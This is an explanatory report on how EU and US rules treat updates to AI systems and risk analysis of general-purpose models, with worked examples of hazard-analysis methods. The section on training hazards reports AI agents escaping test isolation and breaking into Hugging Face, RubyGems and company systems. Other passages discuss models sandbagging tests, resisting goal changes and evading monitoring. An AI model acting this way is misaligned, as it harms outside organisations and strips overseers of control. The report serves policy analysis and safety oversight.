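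The rules also give some companies a reason not to update their systems. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company with an exempt program may put off an improvement that would find more ill patients, because releasing it would subject the program to the whole Act.

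### The American change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

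The FDA's current advice for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced an edition from December 2024. The National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025. The advice itself is not binding, but section 515C is. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications specifies what the manufacturer will change. For the screening program, this might be yearly retraining on photographs from two additional models of camera.
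- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria that the new version has to meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. According to FDA slides on the guidance, it covers each change separately and all of them together.

A predetermined change control plan may cover both changes that engineers make by hand and changes that the software makes automatically, so a model that learns in use can qualify. But in a 2024 draft on plans for all kinds of device, the FDA wanted "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, says the plan for an AI device must be specific to the device's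 intended patients and surroundings. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the changes must stay within the device's intended use, and a change that does not meet the acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

Section 515C also limits how far devices can depart from the versions the FDA examined. Many American devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version later updated under the plan, as the FDA explained in its 2024 edition. The FDA may also require a manufacturer to notify it when a device does not work as intended under the plan.

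The FDA does not appear to publish a count of the devices it has authorised with a plan, so it is hard to tell how often manufacturers use this route or whether the updates they release under it are safe.

### Machines that evolve by design

The EU's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), applies from 20 January 2027. For machines that learn, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that might arise during the machine's life as "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". This duty is limited to hazards that are foreseeable when the manufacturer puts the machine on the market.

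On its own, this would not cover a machine that learns something its maker never intended. Other provisions cover much of what it misses by restricting what the machine can learn. The machine's control system must prevent any change to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

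For example, the robot arm that lifts car doors might learn faster routes between the conveyor and the car. Its manufacturer can't list every route in advance, but could fit a separate controller that keeps the arm inside the fenced area and below a fixed speed, whatever route it learns. The hazard analysis then has to show that the controller works, which is much easier than predicting the routes. An equivalent for the screening program is harder to find, because a wrong "healthy" result looks just like a correct one.

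It is not settled which machines count as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on machinery rules, argues that the term includes models that stop learning before sale, because training was itself a form of evolution. That reading would cover most machine learning. But the risk assessment duty concerns hazards from evolution during the machine's life, and a model that stops learning before sale doesn't evolve afterwards. Excluding such models therefore fits the wording better, although a cautious manufacturer might prepare for the wider reading. The question matters because self-evolving systems that use machine learning for safety functions need an outside assessment. The Commission can add products to the list of those that need one, and one ground for doing so is uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods for new technologies.

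Machinery law also has its own, narrower definition of substantial modification. The change must be one the manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. In addition, it must call for either guards or protective devices that require alterations to the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. (The Commission has yet to add the AI Act's requirements to this regulation.)

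### One update, three answers

Suppose the company retrains its screening program and tests the result. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%, and specificity falls from 88% to 84%.

| Per 10,000 patients | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 450 | 460 |
| Ill patients missed | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,140 | 1,520 |
| All patients sent to a specialist | 1,590 | 1,980 |

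The new version finds ten more ill patients and sends 380 more healthy ones to a specialist, or 38 for each extra case. If the visit means an hour and some eye drops for a healthy patient, many people would accept 38 extra visits to save someone's sight. But if the specialists can see only 1,700 patients a year, 280 flagged patients have to wait. Since 23% of flagged patients are ill, about 65 of those waiting have the disease. An update that looks safer in the table could therefore delay treatment for more ill patients than the ten it newly finds.

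The gain in sensitivity is also less certain than the fall in specificity. If the two versions were equally sensitive and the company tested them on separate groups of this size, a gap of two percentage points or more would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The fall in specificity is much too large to be chance, because it was measured on 9,500 healthy patients rather than 500 ill ones. Testing both versions on the same photographs would give a better comparison.

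Under the American rules, whether the company can release the new version depends on its plan. If the plan allows yearly retraining on condition that sensitivity stays above 89% and specificity above 87%, the new version fails, and the company has to abandon it or make a new submission. If the floor for specificity were 83%, the company could release the new version at once, provided that it met the rest of the protocol. The choice of measure also matters. The program's overall accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, falls from 88.1% to 84.4%, so the update would probably fail a criterion based on overall accuracy even though it would pass one based on missed cases.

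Under the AI Act, the update is a planned change if the company's initial conformity assessment covered retraining and analysed a specificity as low as 84%. Otherwise the company has to decide whether the update affects compliance. The safer conclusion is that the update is a substantial modification, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a third more false alarms is a considerable change in performance. The company could still argue that fewer missed cases mean less risk. Medical device law has its own rules on significant changes, which the company must check separately.

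The company should also be careful how it obtains its figures. If it tests the new version on every tenth patient, an authority might regard that as deploying a modified system. Schnurr identifies this as an open question for updates that companies test in a live service. Testing on stored photographs avoids the problem.

The machinery regulation doesn't cover the screening program, which has no moving parts. But the same percentages could describe an update to a camera that stops the robot arm when it detects a person. The updated camera would miss 8% of people instead of 10%, but it would stop the arm more often when nobody is there. Workers tired of needless stops might tape over the lens, which is foreseeable misuse and could raise the risk. Even so, the update would count as a substantial modification only if it also made one of the listed protective measures necessary, which seems unlikely.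 If the camera had learned the new behaviour by itself after sale, the manufacturer should have foreseen it in the original risk assessment.

A company could also reach 84% gradually. Suppose each yearly update may lose at most one percentage point of specificity compared with the previous version. The program could then fall from 88% to 84% in four updates, all of which pass. The same limit measured from the original version would have blocked the second update. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he wants routine updates to stay outside the rules and worries about the cost of the check. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or advised the series his paper belongs to, and the paper states that the views are his own. For a product that affects health,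 the cost seems modest, because the company only has to keep the original test results and compare each new version with them.

### Can anyone plan for a replaced general-purpose model?

All three regimes favour changes that someone can describe beforehand. Critics can object that this is impossible when a developer replaces a general-purpose model. The screening company knows which photographs it will add when it retrains its own model, but not what data or methods the developer of the letter-reading model will use next year. If the company submitted a plan to adopt "the developer's next model", it would be asking the FDA to authorise a component that nobody has built, and that is hardly a specific modification. Schnurr treats a swapped general-purpose model as a doubtful case under the AI Act as well, because its treatment depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change.

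The company could plan the test without predicting how a new model will behave. It could keep 2,000 letters with verified answers and adopt a new model only if that model extracts the medical history at least as accurately as the old one. This works for errors the company already knows about. But the company chose the letters with the old model's weaknesses in mind, so they may not reveal that the new model leaves out passages about self-harm or follows an instruction hidden in a letter. The company would have to search for hazards again before it could trust the test.

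It could also restrict what the model can do. If the model may only copy a date and a diagnosis from the letter into a form, and the software rejects any entry that does not appear in the letter, the software will block an invented date. The model could still copy the wrong date, but it would have far fewer new ways to cause harm. This restriction resembles the speed limit on the robot arm. It is probably the best answer where the task is narrow, but it gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive.

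The company might gain time through a contract that lets it keep using a fixed version and requires the developer to give notice before withdrawing it. The AI Act helps a little by requiring the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a small company has little bargaining power with a large developer. If it gets six months' notice and a new conformity assessment takes nine, clinics go three months without the letter-reading function.

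Together, these replies answer the objection for a model with a small, checkable task. The company can plan the procedure for replacing the model and treat any unexpected behaviour as an unplanned change that needs a new assessment. The replies are much weaker for an agent, a system that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. A test of a few thousand letters covers little of what an agent might do, and restricting the agent to a form would defeat its purpose.

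Deciding whether a modification is substantial also requires comparing the changed system with the one the provider originally assessed, but a general-purpose assistant that nobody sells for a high-risk use has had no such assessment. Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant for office work, and the developer later adds the ability to plan tasks and use the company's files. Asked to fill a vacancy quickly, the assistant ranks the applicants without being told to. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, but neither the developer nor the employer chose that use. Schnurr considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases and asks the Commission to clarify how the developer and the employer should share responsibility.

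## What must developers of general-purpose models analyse?

Every hazard analysis described so far begins with an intended purpose. The X-ray program sorts scans and the emergency software ranks calls, so an analyst can ask what happens when they do it badly. A general-purpose model has no such starting point, because people use the same model to write code, summarise doctors' letters and plan holidays. Its developer can't list every use, let alone every way each use could hurt someone.

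The AI Act divides hazard analysis between the company that builds a model into a high-risk system and the model's developer. The company analyses the hazards of its particular use under Article 9. The developer has a separate duty under Article 55, which covers only systemic risks from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

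The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk that a model helps thousands of people attack hospital computers would qualify. Confusing the left eye with the right in a doctor's letter would not be a systemic risk, because much weaker models make the same mistake. If an ordinary office assistant that isn't sold for a high-risk use makes this mistake, neither of the Act's two analyses has to cover it.

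### Starting from harms and capabilities

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet the duty in Article 55. Its Safety and Security chapter took about nine months to draft, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, far less time than a European standard usually takes.

Developers who sign the Code must always analyse four risks:

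- The model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause accidents of these kinds.
- Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model ("loss of control").
- The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on research, past incidents and what they know of similar models, then keep those that meet the definition of systemic risk. To help them, the Code lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously. Ten are propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 concern the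 model's surroundings, such as its access to tools and the degree of human oversight.

The filter gives the developer a lot of discretion. Suppose a company lists the risk that lonely users become dependent on its model. It could drop this risk by arguing that older chatbots cause the same dependence, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models. It can't do that with the four named risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside those four in August 2026. A developer that had filtered out every risk to rights should therefore expect questions.

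The Code does not prescribe STPA or any other method for the search. It does require open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, which Schnitzer and colleagues found missing from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### From a scenario to an estimate

For each risk the developer writes scenarios of how it could materialise, then models the pathways that lead to the harm. Imagine a company whose model writes software. One scenario is that criminals use the model to break into European hospitals. Say 200 groups a year attempt this and 1% succeed. The company expects half the groups to use its model and thinks their success rate would rise to 3%. The additional break-ins would be

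200 × 1/2 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 2

a year. The company can study the rise from 1% to 3% by giving two groups of people the same task, one with the model and one without. It is much harder to learn how many criminal groups exist and which model they will choose. If a rival's model is just as helpful, the criminals could use that instead, and the additional harm from this one would be close to zero. But the rival could say the same, and then neither company would count the two break-ins.

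The Code requires developers to estimate probability and severity, either as a figure or in words such as "moderate". Allowing words is reasonable when many of the inputs are guesses, but it also lets a company avoid showing how uncertain its estimates are.

The rules on testing are more demanding. The developer must try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. If nobody qualified was found, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

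The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the model behaves dangerously in 1% of its answers, five samples would include such an answer only

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of the time. The office can ask for more samples, and the developer must volunteer any that materially affect its understanding of a risk, so a great deal depends on the developer's candour.

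### Acceptance criteria and the safety margin

The developer divides each named risk into tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin.

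Suppose the software company tests its new model on 100 break-in exercises. The model completes 38, and the company's next tier begins at 50. After the company tested each of its last three models, outsiders found better ways of using them and completed 6, 9 and 14 more exercises than the company had. If the company adds the average increase, about 10, the new model's score is 48, which is below the tier. If it adds the largest, the score is 52, and the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

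Both margins use the company's own record, one of the factors the Code says a margin should take into account. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the company chooses between them, and its choice determines whether it has to delay the release.

### Updates

The Code's triggers for updating a report are more specific than the AI Act's test for a substantial change, which the previous section described as hard to apply. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a serious incident or near miss. The incident may involve another company's similar model. When the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

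A developer may also have to update its analysis when testing methods materially improve, even if the model hasn't changed. For example, researchers may find a better way to reveal a model's abilities. Few of the rules covered so far address changes in methods of analysis so directly.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their general framework at least once a year. They can skip parts of the assessment for a model that is no more capable than a reference model already found safe. On a natural reading, a model assessed this way should not serve as the reference for the next one. That would prevent the gradual decline that occurred in the screening program, where each update was compared only with the last.

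### The Code's "state of the art"

Much of the Code consists of a fixed duty combined with an open choice of method:

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | four named risks and five areas to search | search method, number and detail of scenarios |
| Testing | open-ended tests, outside evaluators | the tests, which must be at least state of the art |
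| Modelling | must build on the scenarios | the method, which must be at least state of the art |
| Estimating | probability and severity | numbers or words |
| Accepting | measurable tiers for the named risks, a safety margin | where each tier begins, size of the margin |
| Updating | deadlines and examples of triggers | whether a change is material |

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. This is stricter than the "generally accepted good practice" of the draft European standard for high-risk systems, so a developer might have to adopt a promising method that is still experimental.

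Under the Code's definition, the duty stays current without a new edition each time researchers improve a test. But there is no official list of the methods currently at the forefront, so the developer has to decide for itself and record its reasons, and the AI Office may disagree. Choosing methods is harder for risk modelling than for testing, because researchers have less evidence about which models of rare disasters are accurate.

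### Who has signed, and what signing brings

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic has also signed. Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's list. That chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so we can learn little about it from the number of signatories.

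Companies that don't sign the Code must still analyse systemic risks and show by other means that they comply. The European Commission promises signatories "increased trust", and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) mentions legal certainty as a benefit. That certainty is limited because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories gain no presumption of conformity.

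Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard could provide that presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. Standardisation is usually slow, so even if the Commission requested one soon, developers would probably rely on the Code or their own methods for several years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but models released before then have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

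The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other set concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, so it is directly relevant to the analysis of systemic risk.

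The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The blog Bot Mutiny, relying on Euronews, reports in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that the office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under its powers over general-purpose models.

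The Commission also wants to check models itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments, and it has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the AI Office's staff at only about 125. Getting access to models can also be a problem. La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos. The US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad.

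### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
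|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | four named risks, plus others the developer finds | weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised models, loss of control | largely the same as California |
| Who checks | outside evaluators and the AI Office | no compulsory outside audit; the attorney general can sue | a new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
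| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

SB 53 covers a narrower range of harm than the EU Code. It concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not list manipulation, and it includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on hospitals by criminals using a model would therefore fall under the EU Code but probably not under this part of SB 53.

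SB 53 is clearer about what happens inside the company. A developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. SB 53 does not specify which standards, and a developer could comply while using very few. The requirement may still be useful, because a customer or regulator can compare what different companies claim to follow. Leaving the standards unspecified also means legislators avoid naming one that soon becomes outdated.

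Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Another state law affects hazard analysis mainly if it adds harms to the list or assigns the checking to someone else. Otherwise, a developer can largely reuse the framework it wrote for California.

### Hazards during training and testing

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that similar systems had infiltrated RubyGems, a site for programmers, in May. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of a test.

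All of this happened before any release, and whether the AI Act applies at that stage is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules therefore leave people unprotected from dangerous experiments. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

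The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that developers must assess a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A spokesman said the Commission can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission's reading makes good sense for a model that later goes on sale, because a developer can hardly assess the model properly without considering how it behaved in training. The reading is much harder to reconcile with the text when the developer never releases the model. No court has yet ruled on the question, and a company that expected to lose money from an early ruling might prefer to cooperate with the AI Office informally.

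The Code goes further than the undisputed part of the Act. Signatories commit to assess risks throughout development, but they must complete the full assessment only before release and when later changes require an update. During training, lighter tests at points they have chosen are enough, unless the results require more.

The Code's guidance on testing also has a gap. To measure a model's abilities, developers should give evaluators a version with as few safeguards as possible, along with the tools that criminals might use. This makes the test more informative but also more dangerous. In Guide 51's terms, a model that can break into computers is the hazard, and a hazardous situation arises when the isolation fails. The Code does call for isolated environments, but it lists them among measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The detailed security rules cover theft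 of the model much more fully than harm the model could do to outsiders. A developer could follow them carefully without asking what else its agents could reach.

Developers may also have to report such an incident. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, damage to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, but does not mention security breaches. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be. By contrast, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required.

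California's SB 53 covers the development of a model as well as its release, so it avoids much of the European dispute, but the Hugging Face break-in may not have been a reportable incident. To be reportable, a loss of control must cause death or injury, or the model must deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general is investigating the break-in anyway, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, which cites Politico.

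### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers complete a safety case before they begin a large training run. Developers would have to make their argument about a model that does not exist yet, whereas under UL 4600 a carmaker argues that a finished vehicle is acceptably safe.

A developer can't show in advance everything such a model will be able to do. It can make claims about the surroundings, much as the robot arm's manufacturer can limit the arm's speed without predicting its routes. For example, it might claim that agents in training cannot reach outside networks, and that staff will notice and stop any agent that does. Suppose tests suggest that the isolation fails in one run out of 50 and that monitoring misses one failure in 10. An agent would then escape unnoticed in

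1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500

of runs. A company that carries out 1,000 runs a year should expect two such escapes. The calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent. An agent capable enough to get around the isolation may well be better than average at avoiding the monitoring, in which case the real figure is higher.

Writing this down before training would expose the assumption to criticism while the company could still change its plans. The Code already includes parts of this idea. Signatories may continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must estimate when they will reach the next tier. The proposal would move the full argument earlier. Its value would depend on who reads the safety case and whether that person can stop the run. If only the developer's own managers read it, they may be reluctant to postpone a run when they have already reserved the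 computers.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Under both the Code and SB 53, the developer chooses the capability level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. This follows the earlier practice of Anthropic and OpenAI, which published safety frameworks with their own thresholds in 2023, before the Code or SB 53 required one.

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that the developer knows the model best. It has seen the training data, it can run thousands of tests, and it can change a threshold within weeks when a test turns out to be too easy. An authority with 125 staff could not easily do the same for every model. A threshold written into law might also be wrong, and companies would have to follow it until legislators amended it.

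The argument against is that the developer has an interest in the result, since a lower threshold can delay a release while a rival takes the customers. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its April 2025 framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included first confirming that the risks had really changed and saying so publicly. But the clause still lets the least careful company influence how careful the others are. The people who would be harmed by a cyberattack on a hospital have no part in the decision, and most of them may never have used the model.

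The Code has some protections against lenient tiers. The developer must justify its tiers to the AI Office, and outsiders test the model. In a large company that follows the Code's suggested structure, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. These measures make it harder to hide a bad threshold, but they don't establish what a good one is. One company could require stronger safeguards once a model completes 40 of 100 break-in exercises, and another could set the threshold at 60 of the same exercises, each with a plausible justification. If both companies' models completed 46, only the first company's model would need the stronger safeguards.

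The developer's knowledge is a strong reason to let it design and run the tests, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how many additional attacks on hospitals other people should tolerate. A public authority could set that limit, and developers could propose the corresponding test scores. The AI Office is well placed to begin, because it receives every signatory's reports and can ask why one company's threshold is 20 exercises higher than another's.

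## Which hazard-analysis methods work on AI systems?

The AI Act, the draft European standard and the Code of Practice all require companies to look for hazards or risks, but let them choose the method. Engineers already have several methods, most of them older than modern machine learning. In recent years, researchers have tried some of these on AI systems, particularly System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

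An invented example shows how the methods differ. A hospital uses a program with a trained model to recommend an insulin dose before each meal, based on the patient's blood sugar and the meal. A nurse checks the recommendation and starts the pump that delivers the insulin. Because insulin lowers blood sugar, a patient who gets the dose but not the meal can lose consciousness or die.

### Four established methods

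In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. For example, the glucose meter might read too high, or the pump might stick open. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. If the stuck pump gets 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and a meter that reads slightly high gets 4 × 6 × 4 = 96, the team would fix the meter first, even though a stuck pump is far more likely to kill someone.

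FMEA suits the meter and the pump because their makers know how these devices fail. For the trained model, about the only failure an engineer can list in advance is "wrong dose", which covers everything from a rounding error to ten times the right amount.

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers start from one bad outcome, such as an overdose, and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. An overdose occurs if the pump sticks open, or if the program recommends too much *and* the nurse approves it. Say the pump sticks in 1 dose out of 100,000, the program recommends too much in 1 out of 1,000, and the nurse overlooks 1 such error in 20. The probability of an overdose is then about

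1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/20) = 6/100,000

per dose. If the nurse has learned to trust the program and overlooks half of its errors, the result rises to 51 in 100,000. An engineer can measure how often a pump sticks. The program's error rate depends on which patients it meets, and the nurse's depends partly on how the program has performed so far.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from chemical plants. A team goes through the design point by point and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to what the designers intended there. For a model that computes insulin doses, the team would obviously consider "more insulin". "No meal" would lead it to consider a patient who gets a dose without food, but only if the design diagram includes the meal. The team needs a clear statement of the designers' intention at each point, which it has for the dose but not for the thousands of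 numbers the model computes to produce it.

In quantitative risk modelling, the analyst breaks a scenario into steps, gives each a probability and combines them into an overall figure, as in the previous section's estimate of hospital break-ins. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that researchers have done this for AI-assisted cyberattacks, where a public catalogue of attack techniques supplies the steps and decades of records help in estimating the probabilities. They consider the method unusable for loss of control, because nobody has an accepted list of steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. Uncertainty also multiplies across steps, so if an analyst can place each of three probabilities only within a factor of ten, the highest possible product is 1,000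 times the lowest.

Carlucci and colleagues also set aside FMEA and fault trees, arguing that both trace harm to the failure of individual parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that the traditional methods worked best on largely predictable systems that do not learn, where analysts could trace problems to a broken component.

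The objection is a little too strong for fault trees. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Critch and Russell that uses fault trees for risks from AI to society as a whole, and such risks can hardly be traced to a faulty part. An engineer could also include "the patient is fasting" and "nobody told the program" in the tree for the insulin overdose, but she would first have to think of them, and a fault tree gives her little help with that.

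| Method | The analyst's question | What the analyst needs | What the analyst may miss in a learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can each part fail, and what follows? | a list of parts and their failure modes | harm that occurs while every part works |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of events could cause this outcome? | a specific outcome, and failure rates for a numerical result | causes nobody has thought of, error rates that change with the data |
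| HAZOP | What if this were missing, larger or late? | a clear intention at each point of the design | causes inside the model, deliberate evasion |
| Quantitative modelling | How likely is each step? | known steps and past data | new or very rare harms |
| STPA | How could an instruction, or the lack of one, lead to harm? | a diagram of who controls what, and on what information | weaknesses that only tests of the model reveal, the probability of harm |

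### STPA in four steps

STPA grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She argued that accidents in complex systems often arise from poor control over parts that each work as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four steps, which an analyst could apply to the insulin program as follows.

The analyst first identifies the losses the hospital wants to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. Here the loss is a patient's injury or death from low blood sugar, and the hazard, in STPA's sense, is that a patient gets more insulin than they need. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that no patient may get more insulin than they need.

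Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. A doctor sets limits for the program, the program recommends a dose to the nurse, and the nurse starts the pump. The meter reports the patient's blood sugar to the program. The program relies on the kitchen's weekly timetable for mealtimes.

In the third step, the analyst takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "the program recommends a dose", the entries might be:

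| The instruction is unsafe because | Example |
|---|---|
| it is missing | no recommendation, although the patient's blood sugar is dangerously high |
| it causes a hazard | a normal mealtime dose for a patient who will not eat |
| its timing or order is wrong | a dose an hour before the meal arrives |
| it stops too soon or lasts too long | not applicable to a single recommendation, but the pump could run too long |

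In STPA, such an entry is called an unsafe control action. The missing recommendation results in too little insulin, a hazard that isn't on the list yet, so the analyst would go back and add it.

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might occur. Suppose a doctor has told a patient to fast before a scan. The kitchen cancels his lunch, but the weekly timetable still shows a meal at noon, so the program recommends the usual dose. The nurse has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row and starts the pump without looking for a tray. The patient is now in danger, even though every device worked as specified. The hospital could prevent this by sending fasting orders to the program, or by locking the pump until the nurse confirms that the food has arrived.

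STPA is much less helpful for analyzing what happens inside the model. If the program recommended too much insulin for patients with kidney disease because its training data contained few of them, the third step would produce the entry "recommends too much", but identifying the affected patients would require medical knowledge or testing. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. The AI Act and prEN 18228 both require the provider to estimate risks, so a provider that uses STPA needs another method to estimate them.

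### Early trials

In 2022, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI published one of the first hazard analyses of a large AI model, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They examined Codex, which writes computer code, and looked for technical, social, political and economic hazards from releasing such a model. They linked the analysis to tests of how well the model could carry out complex instructions compared with people. OpenAI thus extended hazard analysis well beyond physical injury, but we can't tell from the paper how many hazards the search missed.

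For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners to learn whether people who build AI systems would use the older methods. Their first reactions to FMEA and STPA suggested that both could usefully structure the assessment of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of machine learning companies. These reactions are evidence of whether practitioners would accept the methods, but don't show what they would find with them.

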